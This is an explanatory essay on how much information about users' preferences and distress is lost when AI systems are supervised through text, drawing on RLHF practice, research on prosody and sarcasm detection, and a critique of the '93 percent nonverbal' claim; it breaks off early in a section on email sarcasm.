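# How much preference and distress information is lost when AI is overseen through text alone

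## What can text leave out when people supervise an AI?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn first from a huge amount of writing, then from people who show them good answers and choose between the answers they produce. Once a model is in use, its developer keeps checking how it behaves and, in some cases, how its users are doing. Most of this supervision is done through text. Raters read answers and pick one, and users type what they want. Even when someone talks to a chatbot out loud, the lasting record is usually a written one.

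When people meet in person, messages reach them through several channels, including words, tone of voice, and the face and body. Tone of voice, or prosody, covers the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech. Text keeps only the words, so it may lose much of the evidence about what people prefer and whether they are in distress. Distress here means emotional suffering that may call for a changed response or for help, from ordinary upset to a suicidal crisis. The often-repeated claim that 93 percent of communication is nonverbal is not true in general. How much is lost depends a good deal on where the text came from.

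### Where text stands in for a person

Paid raters supply much of the judgement that shapes a model's manner, through a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model that can already answer questions and has it write two answers to the same prompt. A rater reads both and marks the better one, which produces a preference label. The developer then uses a large collection of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the last stage, the original model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No rater needs to read these later answers, so the raters' preferences reach the model at this stage only as a numerical score.

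Developers use this roundabout method because, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), nobody can write down what people want from an answer as a formula, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. The better answer surely depends on how bad the panic is, which the user's eleven-word message may not show. The rater is usually a paid professional and need not be the person who wrote the prompt, so there may be nobody to ask. AI judges now supply some of the labels that humans used to supply, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still value human labels highly.

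In everyday use, the model itself has to judge whether a user is distressed from what they type. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to recognise signs of distress more reliably, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. In a typed conversation, those signs can only appear in the words, the punctuation or the way the conversation develops.

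People who supervise an AI's voice conversations may still rely partly on text. Older voice systems turned speech into text, passed the text to a language model and read its answer aloud. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, write that these systems ignored cues such as tone and pacing. OpenAI, their employer, has since moved to models that process the sound directly. But parts of its analytics and safety systems still expect separate messages from user and assistant, as in a typed chat, so a server assembles these messages from partial transcripts and the timing of the speech. One set of safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) starts from real users' recordings, which OpenAI transcribes before it generates and grades the model's response. OpenAI also checks conversations as they happen, but does not specify whether those checks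 use the sound or only the words.

The records kept after a spoken conversation are also mostly text. OpenAI keeps the audio of conversations with its current voice model for 30 days, according to the help page *ChatGPT Voice*, while the transcript goes into the user's chat history. OpenAI may train on the transcript, depending on the user's plan and settings, but it trains on the audio only if the user has chosen to share it. Anthropic saves transcripts of spoken conversations the same way it saves typed conversations, according to its *Use voice mode*.

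In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability and emotional dependence in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. They were specifically interested in voice and analysed spoken conversations, but their automatic classifiers worked from transcripts rather than audio.

### Typed words and transcribed speech

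A typed message and a transcript of speech can look identical, but they are different kinds of evidence because people type and speak with different aims.

People who communicate by email, chat or text message find substitutes for the missing social cues, and with enough time they can convey feeling about as well as people who meet in person. The review *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* traces how this view replaced researchers' early belief that typed text was a defective channel because it filtered out those cues. Negative emotions may even be easier to express in writing, where the other person is less present and cannot see the writer.

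In a 2005 experiment reported in *Let me count the ways*, Walther, Loh and Granka asked participants to show more or less liking for a partner, either face to face or in live computer chat. The partners then rated how much liking came across. The ratings were equivalent in the two settings, although people in the chat could use only typed words.

*Read. This. Slowly*, a study of full stops that imitate spoken pauses, lists emoji, abbreviations, deliberate misspellings and odd punctuation among the substitutes for cues that text leaves out. These substitutes change what readers understand. In *Mad or mad-mad*, Upadhyay, Gunraj and Phillips (2023) attached face emoji to neutral text messages, and readers rated the messages more positively with a positive face than with a negative one. In *Emoji can facilitate recognition of conveyed indirect meaning*, Holtgraves and Robinson (2020) used exchanges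 in which one person asks a delicate question and the other replies off the point, a common way of breaking bad news gently. Readers were more likely to recognise the bad news when the reply included an emoji.

Writers compensate in these ways because they know the reader cannot hear them. Speakers have no reason to compensate, and they put part of the message into their voice. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're leaving already?" A writer marks this as a question with a question mark, but a speaker does so by voice, so a transcript without punctuation turns it into a statement. The speaker usually gets no chance to correct this, though OpenAI's dictation feature lets people read and edit a spoken prompt before they send it, so they can put back in writing some of what the transcription dropped.

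Writers can only compensate for what they mean to convey. Participants in the 2005 experiment were instructed to show liking or to hold it back. A person whose voice shakes isn't trying to convey anything by it, and may well not mention it when typing. We can therefore learn little about unintentional signals from the equivalence of chat and conversation in that experiment.

A transcript of speech loses the sound of the voice, but its words may still express more feeling than those of a typed chat. In a preliminary run over 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. Users chose whether to talk or type, so people with more personal things to discuss may have preferred to talk.

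### Four ways for information to go missing

It helps to ask at what point something about a person dropped out, because the remedies have little in common.

Sometimes text lacks information about a person's preferences or distress because the person never expressed it. A user may hide distress in both words and voice, or may not know what they want until they see it. Lambert writes of the "often inexpressible nature" of people's preferences, which is largely why RLHF exists. Even the best recording can't capture what nobody expressed, though a well-chosen question or a better pair of answers to compare may draw it out.

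Transcription sometimes removes signs of preference or distress, such as a sigh before "yes". It can also lose words. OpenAI warns that its voice transcripts are not verbatim and may differ from what people said when speech overlaps or there is background noise. Keeping the audio and using it would solve this problem. OpenAI often has the audio for 30 days, so the information still exists during that time, but a system that receives only the transcript cannot access it.

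Text records can also contain information that no one reads. To protect privacy, Phang and colleagues had no human read the conversations in their platform study. An automatic system applied a fixed set of questions to each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support, and stored only the resulting categories. If a user had described a crisis in plain English but it matched none of the questions, the stored data would not have included it. Information is similarly lost when raters record how strongly they prefer an answer but the developer trains only on which answer they preferred. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) note in *Same Words, Different Judgments* that such either-or labels discard the strength of a preference.

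Sometimes information is missing because nobody asked for it. A comparison of two answers shows which one the rater preferred, but not why, or whether the rater would rather have had something else entirely. Asking users how they feel is also difficult. Phang and colleagues note that people are reluctant to fill in surveys and that those who volunteer may not be typical. Their own pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses. In a separate 28-day trial, which 981 people completed, they paid participants and could ask about their mood every day. They learned, for example, how lonely people reported being before and after the trial, which they could at best have guessed from the chat logs.

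Only the loss from transcription is caused by text itself. Switching to audio would not make anyone review the messages that now go unread. Experiments that compare voice with text mostly measure what sound adds for an attentive listener, so they provide little evidence about a company that already has the relevant sentence on file and has not looked at it.

### Counting the loss in bits

To compare channels it is useful to have a common unit, and information theory supplies one. A bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, like the toss of a fair coin. If one answer is much more likely than the other, there is less to find out and the uncertainty is below one bit. The general formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of an unknown Y is

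H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of each possible answer y. Now suppose we observe something else, X. The uncertainty about Y that remains on average is H(Y|X), and the difference is the mutual information, the number of bits by which X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose a hundred people say "I'm fine", and 20 of them are in distress. Of those 20, 15 speak in a strained tone, as do 8 of the 80 who are fine.

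| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained tone | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| No strain | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Someone who has only the words knows that 20 percent of the speakers are in distress, and nothing about which ones. The uncertainty about any one speaker is

H(Y) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 bits.

Now add the tone. Among the 23 people who sound strained, 15 are in distress, or 65.2 percent. The same formula gives 0.402 + 0.530 = 0.932 bits. Among the 77 who do not, 5 are in distress, or 6.5 percent, which gives 0.256 + 0.091 = 0.347 bits. Weighting each group by its size,

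H(Y|X) = 0.23 × 0.932 + 0.77 × 0.347 = 0.481 bits.

Tone reduces the uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.48 bits, so it carries about 0.24 bits of information, a third of the original uncertainty. A transcript would lose all of that information because everyone used the same words.

For the 23 strained speakers, the listener's uncertainty rose from 0.72 to 0.93 bits. A listener who was fairly confident that one of them was fine now has real doubt, but is better informed. The overall gain in certainty comes from the other 77 speakers. Because mutual information is an average over all the speakers, it can hide large differences between cases.

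Bits also don't measure how useful the information is. Someone who has only the words does best by guessing "not in distress" for every speaker, which is right for 80 speakers out of 100 but misses all 20 who are suffering. A listener who goes by the tone is right for 87, only 7 more, but misses just 5 of the 20, while raising 8 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad it is to miss a case.

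The example is also a hard case for text because it contains only two words. If the same people had talked for ten minutes first, some of the 20 would have mentioned what was wrong, and tone might have added less.

With real data, nobody knows the true frequencies, so researchers have to estimate them. Yadavalli and colleagues train a classifier, a model that predicts Y from X, and use its average prediction error, in bits, in place of H(Y|X). A poor classifier makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the method tends to understate how much information a channel carries. Comparing voice with text takes two classifiers, and if the text classifier is the weaker one, the estimated advantage of voice will be too large.

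## Is 93 percent of communication nonverbal?

The most famous estimate of how much text leaves out is 93 percent. In the usual version, words carry 7 percent of a message, tone of voice 38 percent, and the face or "body language" the other 55. Beattie (2018), in *How Spontaneous Gestures Connect to Thinking*, recalls a credit card advertisement based on the figure. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, searched the web for the claim and found 79 relevant sites, 75 of which repeated it without question. One warned email writers that they must do all of the work with 7 percent of the resources.

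The 93 percent figure comes from two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. Neither measured how much of a message any channel carries, so the figure is not evidence that a developer who supervises an AI through text misses nearly everything.

### Nine words and some photographs

Mehrabian and Morton Wiener wanted to know how listeners respond when a word's meaning and tone don't match. They chose three positive words ("honey", "thanks" and "dear"), three neutral ones ("maybe", "really" and "oh") and three negative ones ("don't", "brute" and "terrible"). Two speakers recorded each word in a positive, a neutral and a negative tone. Six of the nine combinations of word type and tone were mismatched, such as "honey" said with dislike or "brute" said fondly.

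The listeners rated the speaker's attitude towards the imaginary person the speaker was addressing. Mehrabian and Wiener told a third of them to attend only to the meaning of the word, a third to attend only to the tone, and a third to use everything they heard. According to *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?*, a summary of the research, the first group went mostly by the word and the second mostly by the tone, though the word still had some effect on the second group. The third group relied mainly on tone.

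Mehrabian and Susan Ferris then added faces to the experiment and used a single word, "maybe". Speakers said it in tones that suggested liking, neutrality or dislike, and the experimenters paired the recordings with photographs of faces showing the same three attitudes. Participants again estimated how the speaker felt about the other person. Changing Minds' *Mehrabian's communication study* reports that the face counted for more than the voice, by a ratio of about 3 to 2. Lapakko says there were 37 participants, all women studying psychology, while a textbook chapter, *Nonverbal Communication*, says there were 17.

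In neither experiment did anyone judge words, tone and face that all varied together. Mehrabian and Ferris nevertheless suggested at the end of their paper that the three combine as a weighted sum. Mehrabian, in *Silent Messages*, gives the result as a formula:

Total liking = 0.07 × verbal liking + 0.38 × vocal liking + 0.55 × facial liking

*How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?* calls the origin of these numbers unclear, but they fit a simple calculation that links the two experiments through tone, the only channel that varied in both. Tone has about 5.4 times the weight of words (0.38 to 0.07), and the face has about 1.45 times the weight of tone (0.55 to 0.38), which is close to the 3 to 2 ratio from the photographs. If words count as 1, tone is 5.4 and the face is 1.45 × 5.4, or 7.8. The total is 14.2, and dividing each number by it gives 7, 38 and 55 percent.

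This link assumes that tone matters as much relative to the face when the words vary as when the word is always "maybe", which Mehrabian's experiments could not test.

### What the formula predicts

Suppose each channel can run from −1, for strong dislike, to +1, for strong liking. Someone says "thanks" (+1) in a hostile tone (−1) and with a hostile face (−1). The formula gives

0.07 − 0.38 − 0.55 = −0.86.

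When someone says a friendly word in a hostile way, observers will conclude that the speaker dislikes the person addressed, almost as much as if the word had been hostile too. That is believable, since few people would take a snarled "thanks" as gratitude.

The weights describe how observers settle a conflict between word, tone and face, so they don't show that 93 percent of the message was in the voice and face. They can't be worked out from cases where the three agree. If all three are at +1, the total is +1 with any weights that add up to one.

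The formula also has no way to represent a missing channel, and text lacks both tone of voice and facial expression. Setting those two terms to zero would describe a speaker with a neutral voice and a blank expression, so a written "I love you" would score 0.07, barely above indifference. Readers don't take it that way, because they know that text leaves out the writer's voice and face.

People also confuse the weight observers give a cue with the information it carries about what the speaker really feels. The weight measures only how far observers' judgements move when the cue changes. The speakers in the 1967 recordings produced their tones on instruction, so there was no real liking or dislike for listeners to detect.

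*Video Primacy* (Noller, 1985), a review of research on communication channels, distinguishes the channel people rely on most from the one that gives the most accurate judgements. The two can differ. In Noller's earlier work on married couples, husbands in poorly adjusted marriages tended to rely on the channel that served them worst. A heavily weighted cue may therefore be misleading, and someone who loses access to it may even judge better.

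### Mehrabian's disclaimer

Mehrabian has objected to the popular version for decades. *Silent Messages* limits the formula to communications of feelings and attitudes, meaning like and dislike, and rules it out when people are talking about anything else. In a 1995 letter that Lapakko quotes, Mehrabian gave the example of telling someone that an eraser is in the second right-hand drawer of a desk in a third-floor office. It would be absurd to say that the words make up 7 percent of that message. Atkinson (2009) quotes a 2002 email in which Mehrabian was "obviously uncomfortable" about the misquotations and blamed self-styled image and leadership consultants for them. The 1967 paper with Ferris, in a passage reproduced by Changing Minds, already warned that the findings about tone extend safely only to situations where the observer knows nothing else about the relationship between the two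 people.

The eraser example works because tone and gesture cannot give directions. Patterson, Crivelli and Fridlund (2023) point out in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* that nonverbal behaviour has no vocabulary or grammar and cannot make true or false statements. If a friend scowls when asked about the weather, the weather may be bad, or the friend may still be angry about yesterday's argument. Dori-Hacohen (2024) argues in *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal* that someone watching a film in an unknown language might pick up the speaker's stance but certainly not 93 percent of the meaning.

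Some textbook writers who distrust the 93 percent figure give 60 to 65 percent as a more cautious estimate of how much communication is nonverbal. Dori-Hacohen traces that number to the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell, who wrote in 1970 that words probably carry no more than 30 to 35 percent of a conversation. Birdwhistell called this a "present guess" in "pseudostatistics", and Dori-Hacohen suspects it was a joke.

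Mehrabian's disclaimer limits the weights to communication about feelings and attitudes. Preferences and distress fall within those limits, so someone could accept the disclaimer and still think that text keeps only 7 percent of what matters here. Whether they would be right depends on whether the weights still apply to feelings when people say more than one word.

### Whole sentences and better disguises

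In the early 1970s the social psychologist Michael Argyle and colleagues replaced the single words with short speeches. A performer delivered a friendly, a neutral and a hostile message, each in three styles. The hostile style had a harsh voice, a frown with teeth showing and a tense posture, and the friendly one a warm voice, a smile and a relaxed posture. Participants rated each combination from 1, extremely hostile, to 7, extremely friendly. Beattie gives the averages:

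| | Friendly delivery | Neutral delivery | Hostile delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly words | 6.03 | 4.27 | 1.60 |
| Neutral words | 6.03 | 4.10 | 1.37 |
| Hostile words | 5.17 | 2.83 | 1.80 |

Delivery affected the ratings much more than the words did. When the delivery was hostile, participants rated the friendly speech slightly lower than the hostile one. Argyle's team estimated that the nonverbal part had 12.5 times the power of the verbal part. The words had their largest effect in the middle column, where the speaker's face was blank and voice expressionless, so participants had little else to judge by. There, the average rating was 1.44 points lower for hostile wording than for friendly wording.

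Beattie doubts that any of this carries over to ordinary life. The hostile speech was implausibly direct, the styles were caricatures, and Argyle used only one performer and Mehrabian two, so the results may partly reflect how those particular people acted. Real hostility is often less direct. Beattie gives the example "You used to be such a nice person" and asks whether a smile would soften it or make it worse.

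Participants who watch the same speech in three exaggerated styles will also probably realise that the experimenter is interested in style, and may respond accordingly. According to PsyBlog's *What Percentage Of Communication Is Nonverbal?*, Trimboli and Walker found in *Nonverbal dominance in the communication of affect* (1987) that nonverbal cues no longer dominated when they disguised the purpose of the experiment well. PsyBlog suggests that most meaning may therefore come from words, but the result does not support that claim, since the channels may simply be about equal.

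*Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception* (Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues, 1982) describes a 1970s experiment that bears directly on Mehrabian's formula. Bugental and colleagues paired facial expressions with speech whose words and tone agreed with each other but conflicted with the face. By Mehrabian's weights, the face should narrowly outweigh words and tone together, 0.55 to 0.45. A smiling face with negative speech should therefore score +0.10, and a negative face with positive speech −0.10. Observers instead rated the smile with negative speech as the less positive of the two. The face outweighed words alone or tone alone, but not both when they agreed, so the channels don't simply add together with fixed weights.

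Zuckerman and colleagues then ran an experiment with far more speakers. Sixty students each described people they knew, including someone they liked and someone they disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes while hiding or faking their feelings. Nine judges rated the clips in several versions. In some, an electronic filter made the words unintelligible but kept most of the voice's expressive qualities. The judges learned more from seeing the face when the speech was filtered than when they could understand the words. This suggests that using only the word "maybe" gave the face an advantage in the 1967 study, since participants had no other words to judge by.

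Which channel matters most also depends on what people are judging. In a 1978 experiment that Noller reviews, Friedman paired photographs of a teacher's expressions with written sentences. Facial expression most influenced how friendly participants thought the teacher was being to a student, while the sentence most influenced what grade they thought the teacher would probably give. Zuckerman and colleagues found a difference even between feelings, with the face more useful for judging liking and the voice for judging dominance. Noller quotes Ekman and colleagues, who concluded in 1980 that it is "unwise to claim that one channel predominates" when people judge others.

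No single percentage could cover both kinds of question an AI developer deals with. Whether a user thinks an answer is correct is closer to the question about the teacher's grade, and whether the answer hurts the user is closer to the one about the teacher's friendliness.

### When tone contradicts the words

One part of Mehrabian's work has held up fairly well. When words and tone convey different feelings, listeners often rely on the tone. In *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing*, participants listened to words while researchers recorded their brain activity. The participants reacted faster to emotional tone than to emotional meaning, and their brain responses to tone were stronger from the earliest stages of hearing.

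Researchers can now test this with full sentences. *Age-Related Changes in the Perception of Emotions in Speech* uses 50 recordings by a professional actress, including "I won the lottery" spoken sadly. In such tests, listeners rate how much of an emotion they hear, and researchers compare ratings for sentences with the emotion only in the tone to ratings for sentences with it only in the words. The difference varies between people. In *Processing of Spoken Emotions in Schizophrenia*, patients in forensic care gave tone more weight than words, by about one point on the rating scale, while the average difference for patients outside forensic care was zero.

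In 40 of the 50 recordings, the tone clashes with the words, because the test was designed to study such clashes. They are probably much rarer in everyday conversation. Dori-Hacohen cites decades of close observation in which speech and gesture mostly work together, and criticizes Mehrabian for treating the exception as central. When words and nonverbal cues agree, a transcript may keep the gist of a feeling even though it loses the voice. The danger is in the exceptions, such as when someone says "I'm fine" in a strained voice.

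## How much does tone of voice add to the words of a sentence?

"I'm fine" said in a strained voice is an extreme case. In most sentences, the words reveal more. Yadavalli and colleagues estimated how many bits of information a listener gains from tone, on average, about whether a sentence is sarcastic, what emotion it expresses and whether it is a question.

### From prediction errors to bits

Yadavalli and colleagues trained some classifiers on transcripts alone and others on recordings alone. They built the text classifiers on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and most of the audio classifiers on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system.

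A classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and its error on a sentence is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. If it gives "sarcastic" a probability of 80 percent, the error is 0.32 bits when the line is sarcastic and 2.32 bits when it is sincere. The average error is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives an estimate of the mutual information.

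A recording contains the words as well as the tone, so the researchers isolate the tone by subtraction:

I(Y;P|T) ≈ I(Y;A) − I(Y;T),

where Y is the label, A the audio, T the text and P the prosody. The left side is what prosody tells someone who already has the words. Anything else in the recording that helps to predict the label also ends up in this number.

The sarcasm data are 690 short clips from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. The emotion data are podcast utterances, each with one of ten emotion labels. The question data also come from podcasts. An utterance counted as a question if its transcript ended in a question mark, and the researchers then deleted the punctuation so that the text classifier couldn't use it.

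| | Uncertainty at the start | Bits from audio | Bits from text | Bits added by prosody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | about 2.4 | about 0.5 | 0.05 or less | 0.46 |
| Question or not | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 0.27 | 0.38 |

Yadavalli and colleagues report the figures in the last column. They also report that audio resolves 22 percent of the uncertainty about sarcasm and 20 percent about emotion, and that it carries more than ten times as much information as text for both, but only about 2.4 times as much for questions. The other numbers are calculated from these.

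Text conveys questions better than sarcasm because English usually marks questions by word order ("Are you coming?"). Prosody still adds almost twice as many bits for questions as for sarcasm. The ratio for sarcasm is so large mainly because the text classifier learned almost nothing.

### Ten times more, and mostly unknown

A clip starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it is sarcastic. The text removes 0.02 bits and the audio removes 0.22, eleven times as much. Even with the audio, most of the uncertainty (0.78 bits) remains.

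A detector that is equally sure of every answer would be right about 58 percent of the time with the 0.02 bits from the words and about 77 percent of the time with the 0.22 bits from the recording, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a hundred clips, the words would add about 8 correct answers to the 50 expected from guessing, and the recording would add about 27, a little over three times as many. The ratio in bits is larger because, near chance, information grows roughly with the square of the advantage over guessing.

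Yadavalli and colleagues conclude that the text of a single sentence is often not enough to judge sarcasm or emotion, while "local prosody often is sufficient". The second claim seems too strong, since about four fifths of the uncertainty remains.

Some of that remainder may be in the speaker's face. *ProSarc* (2026) presents a sarcasm detector that uses only sound. Human evaluators found that 24 percent of the 50 clips with its least certain classifications required visual cues. Some of the remainder may be in the earlier conversation, and some may be in the voice but in a form these classifiers could not extract.

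Part of the remainder may not be information at all, because no recording can reliably predict a sarcasm label that could easily have gone the other way. The clips come from *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019), for which two graduate students watched each video and decided whether it was sarcastic. They often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.15 on clips from *The Big Bang Theory*, 0.23 after they discussed their differences, and 0.59 on clips from the other sources. A third person settled the disputes.

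### What else the clips give away

The students labelled the clips with the sound on, so the labels record how each line came across to a listener. This favours the audio classifier.

The recordings also contain clues that have little to do with tone. Castro and colleagues used audience laughter to find where to cut the *Big Bang Theory* clips, and any laughter left on the soundtrack counts as prosody in the subtraction. The speaker's identity also counts as prosody, although Yadavalli and colleagues treat it as mostly irrelevant. In this collection, Dorothy from *The Golden Girls* is sarcastic in all her clips. If the same character appears in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising her voice.

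Even the length of a clip helps identify sarcasm. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, reanalysed the same 690 clips and found that the sarcastic ones last 5.77 seconds on average and the sincere ones 4.45. A randomly chosen sarcastic clip is longer than a randomly chosen sincere one about 66 percent of the time. A transcript preserves some of this information, since longer clips tend to have more words, but it omits the pauses and the slow delivery.

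Actors in a comedy also want the audience to notice the sarcasm. *ProSarc* had an F1 score of 75.3 on sitcom clips but only 62.9 on spontaneous podcast speech. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and combines the share of sarcastic clips a detector finds with the share of the clips it flags that are sarcastic.

Finally, Castro and colleagues balanced the 690 clips so that half are sarcastic. In their full set, only 345 of 6,365 clips were sarcastic, or 5.4 percent, even though they had sought out sarcastic characters. At that rate, the uncertainty about whether a clip is sarcastic is only 0.30 bits. The detector that was right 77 percent of the time would provide about 0.05 bits per clip, and five out of six of its alarms would be false. Yadavalli and colleagues expect the ratio of audio to text to be less sensitive to such choices than the number of bits. For anyone monitoring ordinary conversations,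 the number of bits and the false alarms matter more than the ratio.

### A better reader

GPT-2 was already a weak language model a few years ago, and Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might extract more from the text. Sun and colleagues provide a check by giving the same clips to Qwen3-Omni, a much newer model that accepts audio, without training it for the task. They then had a speech synthesiser read each transcript in a neutral voice, which kept the words but removed the actor's delivery.

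With the original recordings, the model ranked a random sarcastic clip above a random sincere one 77.5 percent of the time. With the neutral voice, it did so 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the model's scores for each kind of clip follow bell curves of equal width, these results correspond to roughly 0.18 and 0.08 bits. By this estimate, the original recording carries a little more than twice as much information as the words, instead of eleven times as much, and the delivery adds about 0.10 bits instead of 0.20. The newer model's results may be partly due to its training data, which could have included some of these lines because scripts of famous sitcoms are easy to find online.

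Other experiments find an even smaller gap, or none. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) trained classifiers on an enlarged collection of sitcom clips. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on that collection and on Chinese stand-up comedy, without training it for either. *MuSaG* (2025) compared many models on German speech, so its best text result and its best audio result come from different models. The F1 scores were:

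| | Text | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sitcoms, trained classifiers | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| English sitcoms, untrained model | 53.9 | 58.6 | 61.8 |
| Chinese stand-up, untrained model | 58.4 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| German speech, best model for each | 83.3 | 67.0 | |

A recording includes the words, so a perfect listener would do at least as well with it as with the transcript. When a model scores lower on audio than on text, it has failed to use information in the recording, so low audio scores don't mean that the voice contains little information about sarcasm. The scores do show that the tenfold advantage depends on the classifiers and the data.

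Adding sound can also cause new mistakes. When Li and colleagues added audio to the transcripts of 181 English clips, it corrected 24 of the model's errors but introduced 13, most of them false alarms. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, found the same tendency in two models. Adding the recording to the transcript raised the average F1 score by 1.0 to 6.8 points. But for the newer model in English, the share of clips with missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 percentage points while the share with false alarms rose by 9.8, so total errors rose even though the F1 score improved.

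### What came before the sentence

Yadavalli and colleagues gave their classifiers one utterance at a time. Castro and colleagues describe two sarcastic remarks, one about the sun that makes sense only if you know the conversation is about tanning, and one about taking a Venus flytrap on a date. A reader who has the earlier lines can recognise the sarcasm in both without hearing the voice.

Sun and colleagues tested whether context can stand in for delivery by adding the preceding dialogue, as text, to each clip. The figures are again the percentage of the time that the model ranked a random sarcastic clip above a random sincere one:

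| | No context | With earlier dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| English sitcoms, original voice | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| English sitcoms, neutral voice | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| Mandarin conversations, original voice | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| Mandarin conversations, neutral voice | 69.5 | 76.6 |

In Mandarin, the words in a neutral voice with context did better than the original voice without context, and almost as well as the original voice with context. In English, context helped much less, and most of the gap between the neutral and original voices remained. The two collections also come from different sources, so the contrast may have nothing to do with language.

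An AI developer who reviews a chat log normally has the whole conversation, so the single-sentence estimate fits that case poorly. It fits a short spoken command to a phone much better.

### When tone repeats the words

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), seems to point the other way. It used 585 hours of English audiobooks to train language models to predict how loud and long each word would be, how its pitch would move and whether a pause would follow. The text helped to predict all of these features. For example, the full text provided about 0.7 bits of information on how much a word stands out from the three before it, more than twice as much as the word alone.

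The two findings are consistent because the studies measured different things. Wolf and colleagues asked how well the words predict the tone, while Yadavalli and colleagues asked what the tone conveys about the speaker's meaning once the words are known. A reader can guess from the text that a narrator will slow down and pause at the end of a phrase, but the text may give no hint whether the narrator will read "You came" with delight or dread. Audiobooks probably make the overlap between words and tone look larger than it is in conversation, since narrators work out their delivery from the text.

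The words of a sentence seem to contain almost all the information about grammar that tone of voice carries. In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) measured how much pauses and word duration reveal about sentence structure. In unscripted conversations, word duration alone removed 10.2 percent of the uncertainty about where phrases begin and end. Neither feature added anything measurable for a model that already had the words. The estimated uncertainty even rose slightly when the researchers added them. Extra information can't increase the true uncertainty, so the model handled the combination badly and could have missed a small real contribution.

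Min and colleagues compare this kind of prosody to an error-correcting code, which repeats information so that the receiver can repair a damaged message. A listener who misses a word can use the rhythm to work out the sentence's structure. A transcript leaves out the rhythm, so its reader can't do the same when a word is transcribed wrongly.

### One word, six intentions

Human listeners can do much better than the sarcasm classifiers when the speaker wants to be understood. In *Prosody conveys speaker's intentions* (Hellbernd and Sammler, 2016), four German speakers said "Bier" (beer) or "Bar" (bar) to express criticism, doubt, a suggestion, a warning or a wish, or just to name the thing. They first read a short scenario for each, such as a colleague proposing a beer just before an important meeting (criticism) or a friend about to crash into the mini bar where a glass of beer stands (warning).

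Ten listeners who heard the words without the scenarios picked the correct one of the six intentions 82 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A separate group heard the made-up words "Diem" and "Dahm" and was right 73 percent of the time, so listeners didn't need a meaningful word to recognize the intention.

Six equally likely intentions amount to 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Based on the listeners' right and wrong answers, the tone gave them about 1.6 bits, or 62 percent of that total. A transcript would have given them none, because "Bier" is spelled the same whether it is an invitation or a reproach.

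The listeners also picked up more than general mood. Hellbernd and Sammler had them rate how positive and how excited each recording sounded, then statistically removed the effect of those ratings. Pitch, loudness and length still predicted which intention a second set of listeners heard, though mood explained much of the result for warnings and plain naming.

These conditions were close to ideal for conveying meaning by tone of voice. The speakers were voice professionals who repeated each word until they had eight good versions, and they had only that one word to make their meaning clear. The listeners knew the six options in advance, but they still recognised criticism only 62 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the six, and mistook it for doubt 24 percent of the time. They recognised suggestions 80 percent of the time. Hellbernd and Sammler note that criticism and doubt sound alike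 and are related attitudes, and they expect context to help listeners tell them apart.

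## How often is sarcasm misread in writing?

A typed message has no tone of voice, so sarcasm should be much harder to recognize in writing. How much harder depends a good deal on who chose the words. In two experiments by the same psychologists, people who read e-mailed statements told the sarcastic ones from the serious ones 84 percent of the time in one and 56 percent in the other. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

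### What senders expect

Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley, Jason Parker and Zhi-Wen Ng reported both experiments in *Egocentrism over Email* (2005). They first had students write statements on everyday topics, some sarcastic and some serious, and e-mail them to a partner, who judged which were which. The senders expected their partners to understand 97 percent of the statements, but the partners got 84 percent right.

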